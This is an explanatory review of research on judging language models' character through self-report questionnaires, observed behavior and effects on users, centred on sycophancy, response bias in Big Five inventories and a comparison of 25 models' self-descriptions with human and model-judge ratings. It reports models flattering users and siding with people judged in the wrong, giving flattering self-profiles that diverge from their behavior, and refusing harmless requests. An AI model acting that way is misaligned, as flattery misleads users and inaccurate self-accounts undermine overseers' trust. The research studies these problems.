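# Judging an AI model's character by its effects on the people it talks to

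## Three ways to find out what a model is like

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers often describe a model as having a character as well as skills. Character here means the stable tendencies in how a model treats people and handles tasks across conversations. For example, one model may hedge often, while another may praise every draft a user shows it.

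Researchers can study these tendencies in three ways. The easiest is self-report, which is what a model says about itself, usually by rating statements on a questionnaire. A questionnaire that scores traits this way is called a personality inventory, and the ones researchers most often give to models cover the Big Five, the standard set of human traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers can also study observed behavior, meaning what the model writes or does, by having people or other models rate it or by counting features of the text. Finally, they can study the effect on users, which is the difference between how people think, feel or act after using a model and how they would have without it or with another model.

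### The example of sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm or flatter users more than the facts or fair judgment warrant. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew a model update in 2025 because the model had become too sycophantic.

A model's self-reports give a confusing picture of what it is like. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) had 11 models rate statements about how they intended to act in a specific situation, then gave them a conformity test in the style of the psychologist Solomon Asch. In an earlier version of that test, described in *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a moral dilemma, then answers it again after seeing a user's contrary opinion. Switching to the user's side counts as sycophancy. When the questionnaire and the test were in the same conversation, stated intentions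 matched behavior about as well as they do in people. When they were in separate conversations, the match disappeared. The likely reason is that, in the shared conversation, the model's questionnaire answers were still in the text it was continuing and steered its later replies. Ordinary users don't start a chat with a questionnaire, so the separate conversations are the better guide to normal use.

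Han and colleagues also tried instructing models to take on an agreeable persona. The models' self-rated agreeableness rose steeply and their sycophancy barely moved.

One way to measure observed behavior is to ask people about it. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people across three studies read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The resulting scale has eight statements, including that the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, showed excessive flattery, and appeared eager to please. Chatbots instructed to flatter scored higher than chatbots instructed to challenge the user, as they should if the scale works. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review of how researchers measure sycophancy, found that they mostly don't check whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

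The other option is to count how often models respond in a certain way. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that all 2,000 writers were in the wrong. On average, the 11 models in the study gave the opposite answer in 51% of cases.

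None of this shows that sycophancy affects people. To find out whether it does, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it for eight rounds with a chatbot, which was randomly assigned to be sycophantic or not. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than the other group did, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated their chatbot's replies as better.

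### A definition of character

The word "character" can suggest an inner life, and much of the research tries to do without that suggestion. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a trait purely by what goes into a model and what comes out. Take a set of prompts, or contexts (c), and the model's responses to them (r). A trait measure m is any rule that turns the whole set of pairs into one score s:

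m(⟨(c₀, r₀), …, (cₙ, rₙ)⟩) = s

For sycophancy, m could be the percentage of replies that side with the user, and the trait is the score s. Since a model's replies vary, the researcher draws many samples and calculates their average squared distance from s. The smaller that distance, the more consistently the model exhibits the trait. Suppose one model sides with the user in 69, 70 and 71 percent of replies across three samples, and another in 40, 75 and 95 percent. Both average 70 percent, but only the first is consistent enough to have much of a trait. A character is then a list of such scores, one per trait.

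This definition ties every trait to a particular set of prompts. A model might be consistently deferential about cover letters and not at all about medicine, and a researcher who samples only cover letters would miss the difference. Ward and colleagues also found that truthfulness and harmfulness stayed stable from turn to turn in some contexts, while in others they were "reflective", meaning that the model's later replies mirrored its earlier ones.

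Developers care about this because they are trying to produce a certain character and cannot be sure that they have. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith set out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. They ask the model to weigh a user's long-term flourishing along with immediate interests, and to avoid sycophancy and any reliance that is not in the person's genuine interest. They admit that training is difficult and that behavior may fall short of these ideals. They also want people to come away from conversations "feeling better off". Checking this would require evidence about users, and their feelings alone could mislead, since people in the experiment on personal conflicts liked the sycophantic replies more.

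The stakes for users are more ordinary. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the respondents under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. People who ask for such advice presumably want an outside opinion, but they can't easily tell from one pleasant reply whether they got one.

### Reading the numbers

Studies of character use the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At zero, knowing one score doesn't help you guess the other. The psychologist David Funder gives an example of a moderate correlation in his textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton). If r = .30 between people's ratings of themselves and strangers' ratings of them, then out of 100 people who rate themselves high on a trait, strangers will rate about 65 high and 35 low.

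Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models for sycophancy, running each under 54 combinations of settings and prompts. The correlation between stated intention and behavior was .47 within one conversation and −.07 across separate ones. These correlations show how well stated intentions predict which versions of the same model are sycophantic more often, not how the 11 models compare with each other.

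Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same answer when repeated. In the same experiment, the models' self-reports about sycophancy were fairly repeatable, with a correlation of .59 between the two types of session. Their sycophantic behavior was not repeatable, with a correlation of −.02.

Validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to capture. Funder's chapter for W. W. Norton proposes two checks on any judgment of personality. One is whether it agrees with an outside criterion, such as the judgment of other people who know the person. The other is whether it predicts behavior. If you judge a student to be conscientious and the student arrives on time for nearly every class over the next three semesters, your judgment was probably right. A measure can be reliable and still fail both checks. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior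 Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire whose internal consistency (a form of reliability based on how closely answers about the same trait match) was .93 or higher for every trait. But on average, its scores correlated only .09 with people's ratings of the same models' replies. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that the self-reports of 25 models poorly predicted their choices in scenarios written to match the questionnaire statements.

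A standardized effect, usually written d or given in standard deviations (SD), is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's ratings of how right they were have a standard deviation of 2 points, and two groups' averages differ by 1 point, d = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets readers compare studies that used different scales. Psychologists commonly treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

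A randomized trial is an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance, so that later differences between the groups can be attributed to the conditions. If 200 of 800 participants are stubborn by nature, about 100 of them will land in each half, so stubbornness can't explain much of a gap between the halves. The result still depends on the comparator, which is whatever the tested model is compared with. In the experiment on personal conflicts, both groups talked to an AI. The one-point gap is therefore a difference between the effects of two kinds of chatbot, and either group might have done better or worse by talking to nobody.

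### How people judge one another

Psychologists were studying unreliable self-description long before chatbots existed. People know some things about themselves that nobody else does, but Funder's chapter *Accurate Self-Knowledge* (W. W. Norton) describes a study in which acquaintances' judgments predicted a person's later behavior better than the person's own judgments in nearly every comparison, on traits such as assertiveness and talkativeness. Funder's explanation is that traits are relative. To know that you are short-tempered, you have to know how other people would treat the same rude airline clerk, and you mostly see only your own response, which feels like the natural one.

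Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, predicted that people would be better judges of their own hard-to-observe traits, such as neuroticism, and that others would be better judges of traits that are flattering or embarrassing to have, such as intellect. She had 165 people rate themselves and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. She then compared the ratings with an independent standard, the participants' behavior in the laboratory. To measure anxiety, for instance, she had participants give a speech about their own bodies to a stern experimenter, and coders counted nervous movements on the video. Her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), reports that self-ratings were more accurate for anxiety and self-esteem, that friends were more accurate for intelligence and creativity, and that the two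 were about equally accurate for talkativeness. The friends' ratings were too generous, but the people they rated highest did score highest.

Sycophancy in a model resembles the traits that friends judged better, since it shows in behavior and nobody wants to admit to it. This is only an analogy, so it can suggest where to look first but can't show whether a model has the kind of inner access that makes people good judges of their own anxiety.

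Observers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Funder's chapter for W. W. Norton describes an experiment in which judges watched videotapes of a stranger in conversation. Those who saw 5 minutes agreed with each other almost as well as those who saw 30 (.24 against .26). Agreement with the stranger's self-description improved more, from .21 to .27. Funder thinks early judgments rest on stereotypes that the judges share. Raters who see one short excerpt from a chatbot may well agree for the same reason.

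Researchers have also studied people by their effects on others. In *The way you make me feel*, Eisenkraft and Elfenbein (2010) studied 48 work groups to measure how far particular people consistently bring out particular feelings in those around them, which they call affective presence. When everyone in a group deals with everyone else, researchers can separate what a person tends to feel in any company from what that person tends to make others feel. People's own dispositions explained 31% of the variation in their positive feelings, and the affective presence of others explained 10%. For negative feelings the figures were 19% and 23%, so the affective presence of others mattered at least as much as disposition. Together, the two explained less than half of the variation in either kind of feeling.

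### The case for judging by effects, and an objection

Advocates of judging models by their effects criticize benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The introduction to ImpactBench (the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans), from the MIT Media Lab, argues that these tests measure what models can do but neglect what they do to people. ImpactBench treats impact as something that arises between a model and a person and builds up over time, so it tests whole conversations rather than single replies. It also acknowledges that its own scores fall short of measuring this impact. The scores come from conversations with simulated users, which are language models playing the human side, and behaving in ways meant to support people's independence doesn't by itself make anyone more independent.

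A more ambitious version of the case draws on the psychology of wellbeing, which already has tested questionnaires for things like autonomy, purpose and hope, and randomized trials of what improves them. A developer that hopes its model's character will help users flourish could use this research to choose what to train for, then follow users over months to see whether their scores rise. It appears that no one has tested whether a model trained this way would improve its users' wellbeing.

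The meaning of some character words is another reason to judge a model by its effects on people. Vazire points out in an essay for the National Humanities Center that how funny you are, or whether you are a good leader, depends partly on how others react, however you see yourself. The same seems true of "encouraging" and "manipulative", which people often use to describe a chatbot's character.

The objection is that an effect also depends on the user. The same reassuring reply may calm an anxious person and leave an arrogant one more convinced of a mistake. The setting matters too. In a companion experiment, Cheng and colleagues had people read a single reply to an invented conflict and answer as if the conflict were their own. Sycophancy shifted their sense of being in the right by about two points, twice the shift in the live conversations. Both results depend on more than the model. Randomly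 assigning users to models partly answers the objection, because each model gets a similar mix of users and the remaining gap comes from the models. But that gap could be different for other people with other conflicts.

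## Personality inventories answered by 56 models

A personality inventory doesn't involve users, so it avoids the problem of differences between them. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a Big Five inventory that 20,993 people had also answered, and compared the results. They concluded that the models' scores differed mostly because of answering habits, such as picking high numbers whatever the statement, and only slightly because of anything resembling personality.

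The inventory has 300 statements, 60 for each of the Big Five traits. Meyer and colleagues gave each model every statement in a new conversation, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and had it reply with only a number from 1 to 5. Forty-six of the models were open models, which anyone can download and run. The other ten were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The models also took 24 tests of willingness to take risks, some of which were questionnaires and others choices between gambles. In an earlier study, 1,507 people had taken the same tests.

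### Forward and reverse items

Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises your score on a trait, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. If someone agrees with both, their answers probably reflect how they fill in questionnaires more than how anxious they are.

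In psychology, response bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of what the statement says. The best-known kind is acquiescence, the tendency to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that this effect is around 10% in surveys of people.

Meyer and colleagues write a respondent's answer to an item, x, as follows:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

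Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's level of the trait is θ, the bias is b, and ε is random noise. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Since k doesn't multiply b, bias pushes the answers to both kinds of item in the same direction. Averaging over many items makes the noise roughly cancel out, which leaves:

forward average = θ + b

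reverse average = 2m − θ + b

Compare two respondents who have the same bias, one of whom is a point higher on the trait. That respondent's forward average will be a point higher and the reverse average a point lower. So if respondents differ mainly in their traits, the two averages move in opposite directions across the sample, and the correlation between them is negative. If two respondents instead have the same trait level and one has a point more bias, both of that respondent's averages will be a point higher. A sample that differs mainly in bias therefore gives a positive correlation. More exactly, if trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance of the two averages (the correlation before scaling) is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait:

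Cov(forward, reverse) = σ²(b) − σ²(θ)

People and models fell on opposite sides of zero for every trait. The last column excludes the five models that gave the same number for all 300 statements.

| Trait | 20,993 people | All 56 models | 51 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 | +.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 | +.57 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 | +.74 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 | +.55 |
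| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 | +.59 |

The share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + r) / 2, where r is one of these correlations. For neuroticism, the share is 9% among people and 84% among models. Across the five traits, it ranges from 9% to 16% among people and from 81% to 90% among models. Any noise left in the averages pulls both sets of figures toward 50%, so the true gap is probably a little wider.

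The percentages are shares of the differences between respondents' scores. If all 56 models were equally calm, small differences in bias would account for nearly all of the variation in their neuroticism scores. Some models could therefore have very little bias even when the share is 84%.

### One model with two profiles

Take an invented model that averages 4.5 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 4.1 on the reverse-keyed ones. It has, in effect, agreed that it is talkative and also that it is quiet. Solving the two equations above gives:

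θ = m + (forward − reverse) / 2 = 3 + 0.2 = 3.2

b = (forward + reverse) / 2 − m = 4.3 − 3 = 1.3

The model is barely more extraverted than the midpoint, but it has a strong habit of agreeing. A researcher who used only the forward items would score it 4.5 out of 5 and call it outgoing. With only the reverse items, the researcher would reverse the raw score of 4.1 and get 6 − 4.1 = 1.9, which looks shy. The gap between the two scores, 2.6, is twice the agreement bias. If the model has the same bias on every trait, it will look high on all of them, including neuroticism, when tested with forward items alone, and low on all of them with reverse items alone.

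Meyer and colleagues ran this comparison on the 14 measures that had enough items of both kinds. On their index of bias, the average person scored 0.09, the commercial models averaged 0.23 and the open models averaged 0.48. The worst model scored 0.99. Even the profiles of leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 changed substantially with the choice of items.

They call the remedy "response orthogonality", the proportion of items on which trait and bias favor opposite answers. A questionnaire with only forward items has none, so nobody can tell from its scores whether a respondent has the trait or just tends to pick high numbers. If a model tends to agree with every item, the questionnaire will also look very reliable, because the usual statistics treat that agreement as a sign that the items measure the same thing. Once half of the items are reverse-keyed, the same habit makes the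 answers to the two halves contradict each other.

On those of the 29 measures (the 24 risk tests and the five trait scales) with few or no reverse items, the models' internal consistency was between .85 and .96 by the standard coefficient, which most researchers would consider good. On balanced measures it fell to around zero or below. The correlation between a measure's proportion of reverse items and its apparent consistency was −.95 for models and −.41 for people. The researchers varied whether the model could see earlier items, how they extracted its answer, and the order of the options, and the correlation for models stayed at −.83 or stronger in all ten conditions. Models often make mistakes with the word "not", but removing the reverse items that contain a negation hardly changed the inventory results.

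Response bias can affect tests of behavior as well as self-descriptions, and it affected the gambles. A model that tends to choose option B will look risk-seeking if B is always the risky option and risk-averse if B is always the safe one. The bias was larger on the risk measures than on the personality inventory (0.51 against 0.30 on the same index).

### Do models answer to look good?

Developers train models to be helpful and inoffensive, so the bias could come from a tendency to give answers that make a good impression, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Models do show this tendency. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a 100-item Big Five inventory and varied the number of items per prompt. With one item per prompt, GPT-4's average scores were near the middle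 of the five-point scale, from 2.87 for neuroticism to 3.64 for agreeableness. With 20 items per prompt, its neuroticism score fell to 2.02 and the other four rose to between 3.74 and 4.41. On average, the scores moved by 1.2 human standard deviations, a very large shift.

This is probably because several items together make it obvious what the test is. When the researchers showed them five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect on its scores as giving it five items at once. Models can learn what such tests look like during training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that most of them had learned widely used inventories this way.

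Salecha and colleagues also reworded the inventory so that every item was reverse-keyed, meaning that agreeing with it lowered the trait score. If GPT-4 had only become more likely to agree as the number of items grew, its agreeableness score should have fallen. The scores still moved in the desirable direction overall, but by 0.54 standard deviations instead of 1.2. A tendency to agree may therefore explain part of the original shift, but not all of it.

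However, social desirability is a poor explanation of what Meyer and colleagues found. A model whose answers make it look agreeable will agree with the forward-keyed agreeableness items and disagree with the reverse-keyed ones, as a truly agreeable respondent would. In the equation, this pattern counts as trait and makes the correlation between the two averages more negative, but the models' correlations were strongly positive.

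Some models were also biased toward high numbers and others toward low ones. A general tendency to agree or to please should have pushed most of them in the same direction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar split on yes-or-no questions, with some models strongly inclined to answer yes and others no.

The two biases change in opposite directions as models improve. Salecha and colleagues found more social desirability bias in larger and newer models. Raising the number of items per prompt from one to ten shifted Llama 2's scores by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. Response bias was somewhat smaller in more capable models. Among the open models in Meyer and colleagues' sample, the correlation between size and bias was weak, between −.14 and −.25, and not statistically significant for any trait. The commercial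 models were less biased than the open ones, clearly so on agreeableness and neuroticism, but they still had about twice the bias of a typical person on openness and extraversion. These comparisons are rough because the sample included only ten commercial models.

These findings are compatible with Salecha and colleagues' result. Meyer and colleagues' main experiment used one item per conversation, the condition in which GPT-4 had shown the least social desirability bias. Their models also clustered near the midpoint of each trait. If all models made themselves look better by the same amount, the average score would change but the differences between models would not, so an analysis of those differences would miss the bias.

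Models that answer a whole personality inventory often produce a flattering profile. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, against 3.55 and 3.04 for people. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answer as 50 invented people, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, every model's scores moved in the desirable direction on all five traits. They moved much less when the models instead had to choose between two equally desirable statements about different traits. This suggests that rating scales make faking easy, but it doesn't show how much models fake unprompted, because these models were told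 to fake.

Meyer and colleagues don't know what causes response bias. A model that tends toward high numbers in one part of an inventory usually does so in the rest, though the pattern carries over less well to other kinds of test. The bias is therefore a stable tendency of the model in a narrow sense, but it concerns rating scales and option labels, which have little to do with how a model treats people.

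### 244 models and six features of personality

A month later, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) published *Personality Without Persons?*, a larger study. They first assessed whether the statements in five Big Five inventories make sense for a language model. The original statements did not meet their standard, but statements adapted for models could. The researchers then gave the best of the inventories to 244 models from 49 families. Only 3% of the variation in scores was between models, so knowing the model would barely help you guess its score.

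That 3% is a share of all the variation in scores, while Meyer and colleagues' 81% to 90% is the share of the variation between models that comes from bias. Both figures can be right, and if they are, these inventories capture very little about how models differ in personality.

Four of the five traits also correlated with one another at .92 or more, so a model's score on one practically determined its scores on the other three. Social desirability may be part of the reason. Zierahn and colleagues found that the same models had more desirable scores after instruction training than before it. If some models have had more of this training than others, or a more effective kind, their desirable traits would rise together. The earlier *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* also failed to find the five-trait structure seen in humans, and the models it tested often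 agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

A few months before the large study, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) asked in *LLMs Aren't Human* whether it makes sense to say a model has a personality. They compared the published evidence with six features that psychologists expect of a personality trait, and judged that models don't fully meet any of them.

A trait should be an internal disposition, and the evidence that models have such dispositions is mixed, because a model's answers often agree with one another but change with the format of the test. A trait should also be stable over time, but few studies have checked this properly. It should be consistent across situations, yet small changes to a prompt alter the scores, and models adapt their answers to whoever they are talking to. It should vary between individuals, but most models show much the same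 desirable profile. It should affect behavior, and studies conflict on whether it does. Han and colleagues are among those who found that self-reports rarely predict behavior. Finally, a trait should be a sensible description of the individual, but an item such as "I leave my belongings around" doesn't make sense for a computer program.

These six tests don't matter equally for character as Ward and colleagues define it. Their definition requires only that a model score consistently over a stated set of prompts, and a model can do that while failing the first and last tests. Sensitivity to small changes in a prompt is a more serious problem, because the score may then reflect the prompt as much as the model.

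Zierahn and colleagues propose that researchers stop asking whether a model is agreeable or conscientious and instead study how different response styles affect the outcome when people and models work together. This is close to judging a model by its effects.

### What survives of an earlier, more favorable result

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) had reached a much more favorable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, using a 300-item inventory of the same kind. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, was published in 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School announced it in *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) as the "first scientifically validated personality test framework" for popular chatbots.

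The researchers gave each of 18 models 1,250 versions of the inventory. Each version combined one of 50 short biographies, such as one about a person who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter, with one of five ways of introducing a statement and one of five ways of presenting the answers. They analyzed each model's 1,250 sets of answers much as a psychologist would analyze the answers of 1,250 people.

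Most instruction-trained models did well. GPT-4o's scores correlated .90 on average with its scores on a second, shorter inventory. Scores also correlated with results on other questionnaires as they do in people. In most of the larger models, for example, high agreeableness went with low aggression. Models without instruction training mostly failed these checks, and their scores on the two inventories hardly correlated.

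Serapio-García and colleagues could also set the level of a trait. They described a personality to the model using adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent", with words like "extremely" and "a bit" to make nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models they tried this on, the requested level and the resulting score had an average correlation of at least .80. The requested personality also affected the social media posts that the more capable models wrote.

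Much of what Serapio-García and colleagues found is compatible with the later criticism, because it concerns variation within a model. They compared 1,250 versions of one model's answers, most differing in the biography the model had to match, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models in their default state. The earlier study's inventory has nearly equal numbers of forward and reverse items, so by Meyer and colleagues' reasoning, a habit of agreeing couldn't have produced the high consistency it found. A capable model seems able to answer a questionnaire roughly as a described person would. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) also accepts that instructions to match a biography reliably move scores the intended way, but warns that rewording a prompt or reordering the answers can move them too.

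A model's ability to play a personality doesn't show that it has that personality. An actor who convincingly plays both a saint and a murderer has shown skill, but you would still know little about the actor's own character. The validity checks were also less demanding than they sound, because most of them compared one questionnaire with another. A model that has learned from its training text that agreeable people are seldom aggressive could pass such a check however it actually behaved.

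Researchers still give personality inventories to models, but some now make weaker claims about the results. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses "personality" to mean patterns in questionnaire responses and warns against treating its profiles as evidence of traits in the human sense.

### Differences that inventories miss

Models do differ from one another. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as morality, concreteness and excitement, and collected 74.9 million ratings. Because every model rated the same words several times, they could separate a model's general preference for high or low numbers from its reactions to particular words. A model that rates everything as highly moral has a response bias, but if it rates one word as unusually moral compared with both its own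 other ratings and other models' ratings of that word, it has something more like an opinion.

These word-by-word differences made up 16.9% of the variation on average. They were largest for how strongly a word suggests a gender (34.0%) and smallest for how pleasant it is (4.8%), which the models mostly agreed on. They also formed a pattern specific to each model, since a model's unusual ratings on one quality were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the others than from other models' unusual ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether this pattern predicts anything about how a model behaves.

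## Self-descriptions compared with behavior in 25 models

When Big Five scores fail to predict what a model does, models' descriptions of themselves may be uninformative, or human traits may be a poor way of describing how models differ. Contreras, an independent researcher, tried to separate these explanations by writing a questionnaire about habits that chatbots actually have. He then compared the answers with what the same models wrote in reply to ordinary requests.

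### A questionnaire about chatbot habits

Contreras started from tendencies that other researchers had reported in models, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging, and adding unwanted information. He sorted them under 12 headings and wrote 25 items for each, 300 in all. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 were short scenarios with four possible responses.

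The statements describe what a model does rather than what it feels. They contain no self-criticism or words like "always", because these tend to get the same answer from every model. For example, models all deny doing anything "unnecessarily", so a statement about refusals instead describes declining requests that others might accept.

Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models of early 2026. To find related habits, Contreras used factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together. A hundred of the 240 statements fell cleanly into five groups, or factors.

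| Factor | A high score means that the model describes itself as | Items | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapting to the user and engaging with the request | 29 | .972 |
| Deference | staying within the request and withholding judgment | 26 | .974 |
| Guardedness | cautious, and ready to refuse ambiguous requests | 16 | .936 |
| Boldness | original, confident and opinionated | 10 | .930 |
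| Verbosity | adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help | 19 | .940 |

The questionnaire is excellent by the usual standards. The same five factors appeared in the first 15 runs and the last 15, and the models' scores in the two halves correlated at .965 or higher. None of the factors correlated significantly with a Big Five trait after correction for the number of comparisons, so they were not the Big Five under new names.

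However, there were warning signs even before the models' self-reports were compared with their behavior. The two kinds of self-report, statements and 60 scenarios, covered the same 12 headings but ranked the models in unrelated orders (the average correlation was −.07).

The scoring key is another reason for caution, because every item within a factor counts in the same direction. A model gets a high score for boldness by agreeing with all ten boldness items, and a high score for responsiveness by disagreeing with all 29 responsiveness items, even though some of them contradict each other. For example, a model raises its responsiveness score by disagreeing that it follows instructions exactly, and also by disagreeing that it treats instructions as only a starting point. Some of the consistency may therefore be response bias. Contreras accepts that a habit of agreeing may have inflated it,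 although he measured only small gaps between forward and reverse items. If the bias is larger than he thinks, a poor match with behavior is partly due to this questionnaire and is weaker evidence about self-report in general.

### What other people saw

To observe the models' behavior, Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the casual style of real users, four for each factor. In one, someone plans to boil an expensive dry-aged steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts, and the model can defer or object. Another asks for the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, which a model can answer briefly or at length. Each model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 2,500 replies.

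A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies, and nearly every reply got at least two ratings. The raters were reading someone else's conversation, unlike users who rate a chatbot after talking to it themselves. For each reply they rated five statements, one per factor. The guardedness statement was that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Three leading models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also served as judges, rating the same statements. Together they covered all 2,500 replies, and none rated a model from its own developer.

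Contreras then averaged each model's scores and calculated how closely the three sources agreed across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

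People and judges noticed many of the same differences between models, and their ratings had an average correlation of .51. The models' descriptions of themselves mostly missed those differences, and their correlation with the ratings was only .09. That low correlation would mean little if the ratings had been mostly noise, because no questionnaire could then have predicted them, but the agreement between people and judges shows that they were not.

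Guardedness is the clearest case, because people and judges agreed about it most. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model (−0.32 standard deviations), but people rated it much more guarded than average (+1.92), the second-highest rating of the 25. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average (−1.98), but people rated it slightly more guarded than average (+0.27).

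Contreras suggests, as one explanation, that developers train models to value caution, so models describe themselves as careful however they behave. This can't be the full explanation, because the models described their caution quite differently, with average guardedness scores ranging from 2.77 to 4.67 on the five-point scale.

Raters might misjudge a model, so Contreras also counted features of the text. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote and .35 with the number of times it offered further help. He also counted refusal phrases as a check on guardedness, but people rated models that used more of them as less guarded, so he rightly didn't interpret that count.

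### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Another objection is that each model's human score came from only about 37 ratings, so chance played a large part in it. Random error in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them. If you weighed 25 people on an erratic scale, the readings would correlate less with their heights than their true weights do.

Psychologists have a standard correction for this, which requires an estimate of how reliable each measure is. Contreras split each model's ratings into two random halves, averaged each half, and checked how well the two sets of averages agreed across models. After an adjustment for the fact that half the ratings are less reliable than all of them, this gave a reliability of .31 for verbosity. The self-reports were much more stable, at .99. The correction is:

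corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

For verbosity, the bottom of the fraction is √(.99 × .31), or about .56. This is the highest correlation you would expect to observe, even if models' self-descriptions matched their true verbosity perfectly, because the measurements are noisy. Dividing the observed correlation of .40 by .56 gives .71, so models' self-descriptions may match their true verbosity fairly well.

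For the other four factors, the corrected correlations run from −.18 to .26. The ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five (.62), which would allow an observed correlation of up to about .78. The observed correlation was −.14, and noise can't explain a gap that large.

The correction also widens the margin of error. Before correction, the 95% confidence interval for verbosity ran from −.18 to .70. Dividing both ends by .56 gives a range from about −.3 to above 1, the highest possible correlation. The corrected estimate of .71 is a reasonable best guess, but the data are also compatible with no relationship.

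### When models judge other models

Judges were cheap enough to rate every reply, while people rated 300, but the judges' ratings may be misleading. Self-reports of responsiveness correlated .53 with the judges' ratings and only .18 with people's, so a developer who checked this part of the questionnaire against judges alone would conclude that it worked quite well.

Contreras suspects that training gives models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. This idea could shape both how a model describes itself and what a judge rewards in another model's reply. Self-reports and judges' ratings would then agree about something that people don't notice or don't care about. The usual precaution of using several judges and checking that they agree wouldn't help if they all had the same bias.

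Other researchers have found that judges also have simpler biases, favoring longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own writing. In this study, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. The judges were close to just measuring length, while people presumably also considered whether the extra words were useful. But length doesn't explain the result for responsiveness. The correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings was still .67 after Contreras statistically removed the effects of length, formatting and exclamation marks.

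He also tested whether self-reports, people and judges could all be measuring the same thing with different amounts of error. Suppose that a single underlying quality, true responsiveness, correlates a with self-reports, b with judges' ratings and c with people's ratings, and that nothing else connects the three. Then:

self-report and judges = ab

people and judges = bc

self-report and people = ac

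The product of the first two correlations is ab²c, which can't be more than ac because b² can't be more than 1. The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should therefore be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed value was .18, which suggests that self-reports and judges' ratings share something that people's ratings lack.

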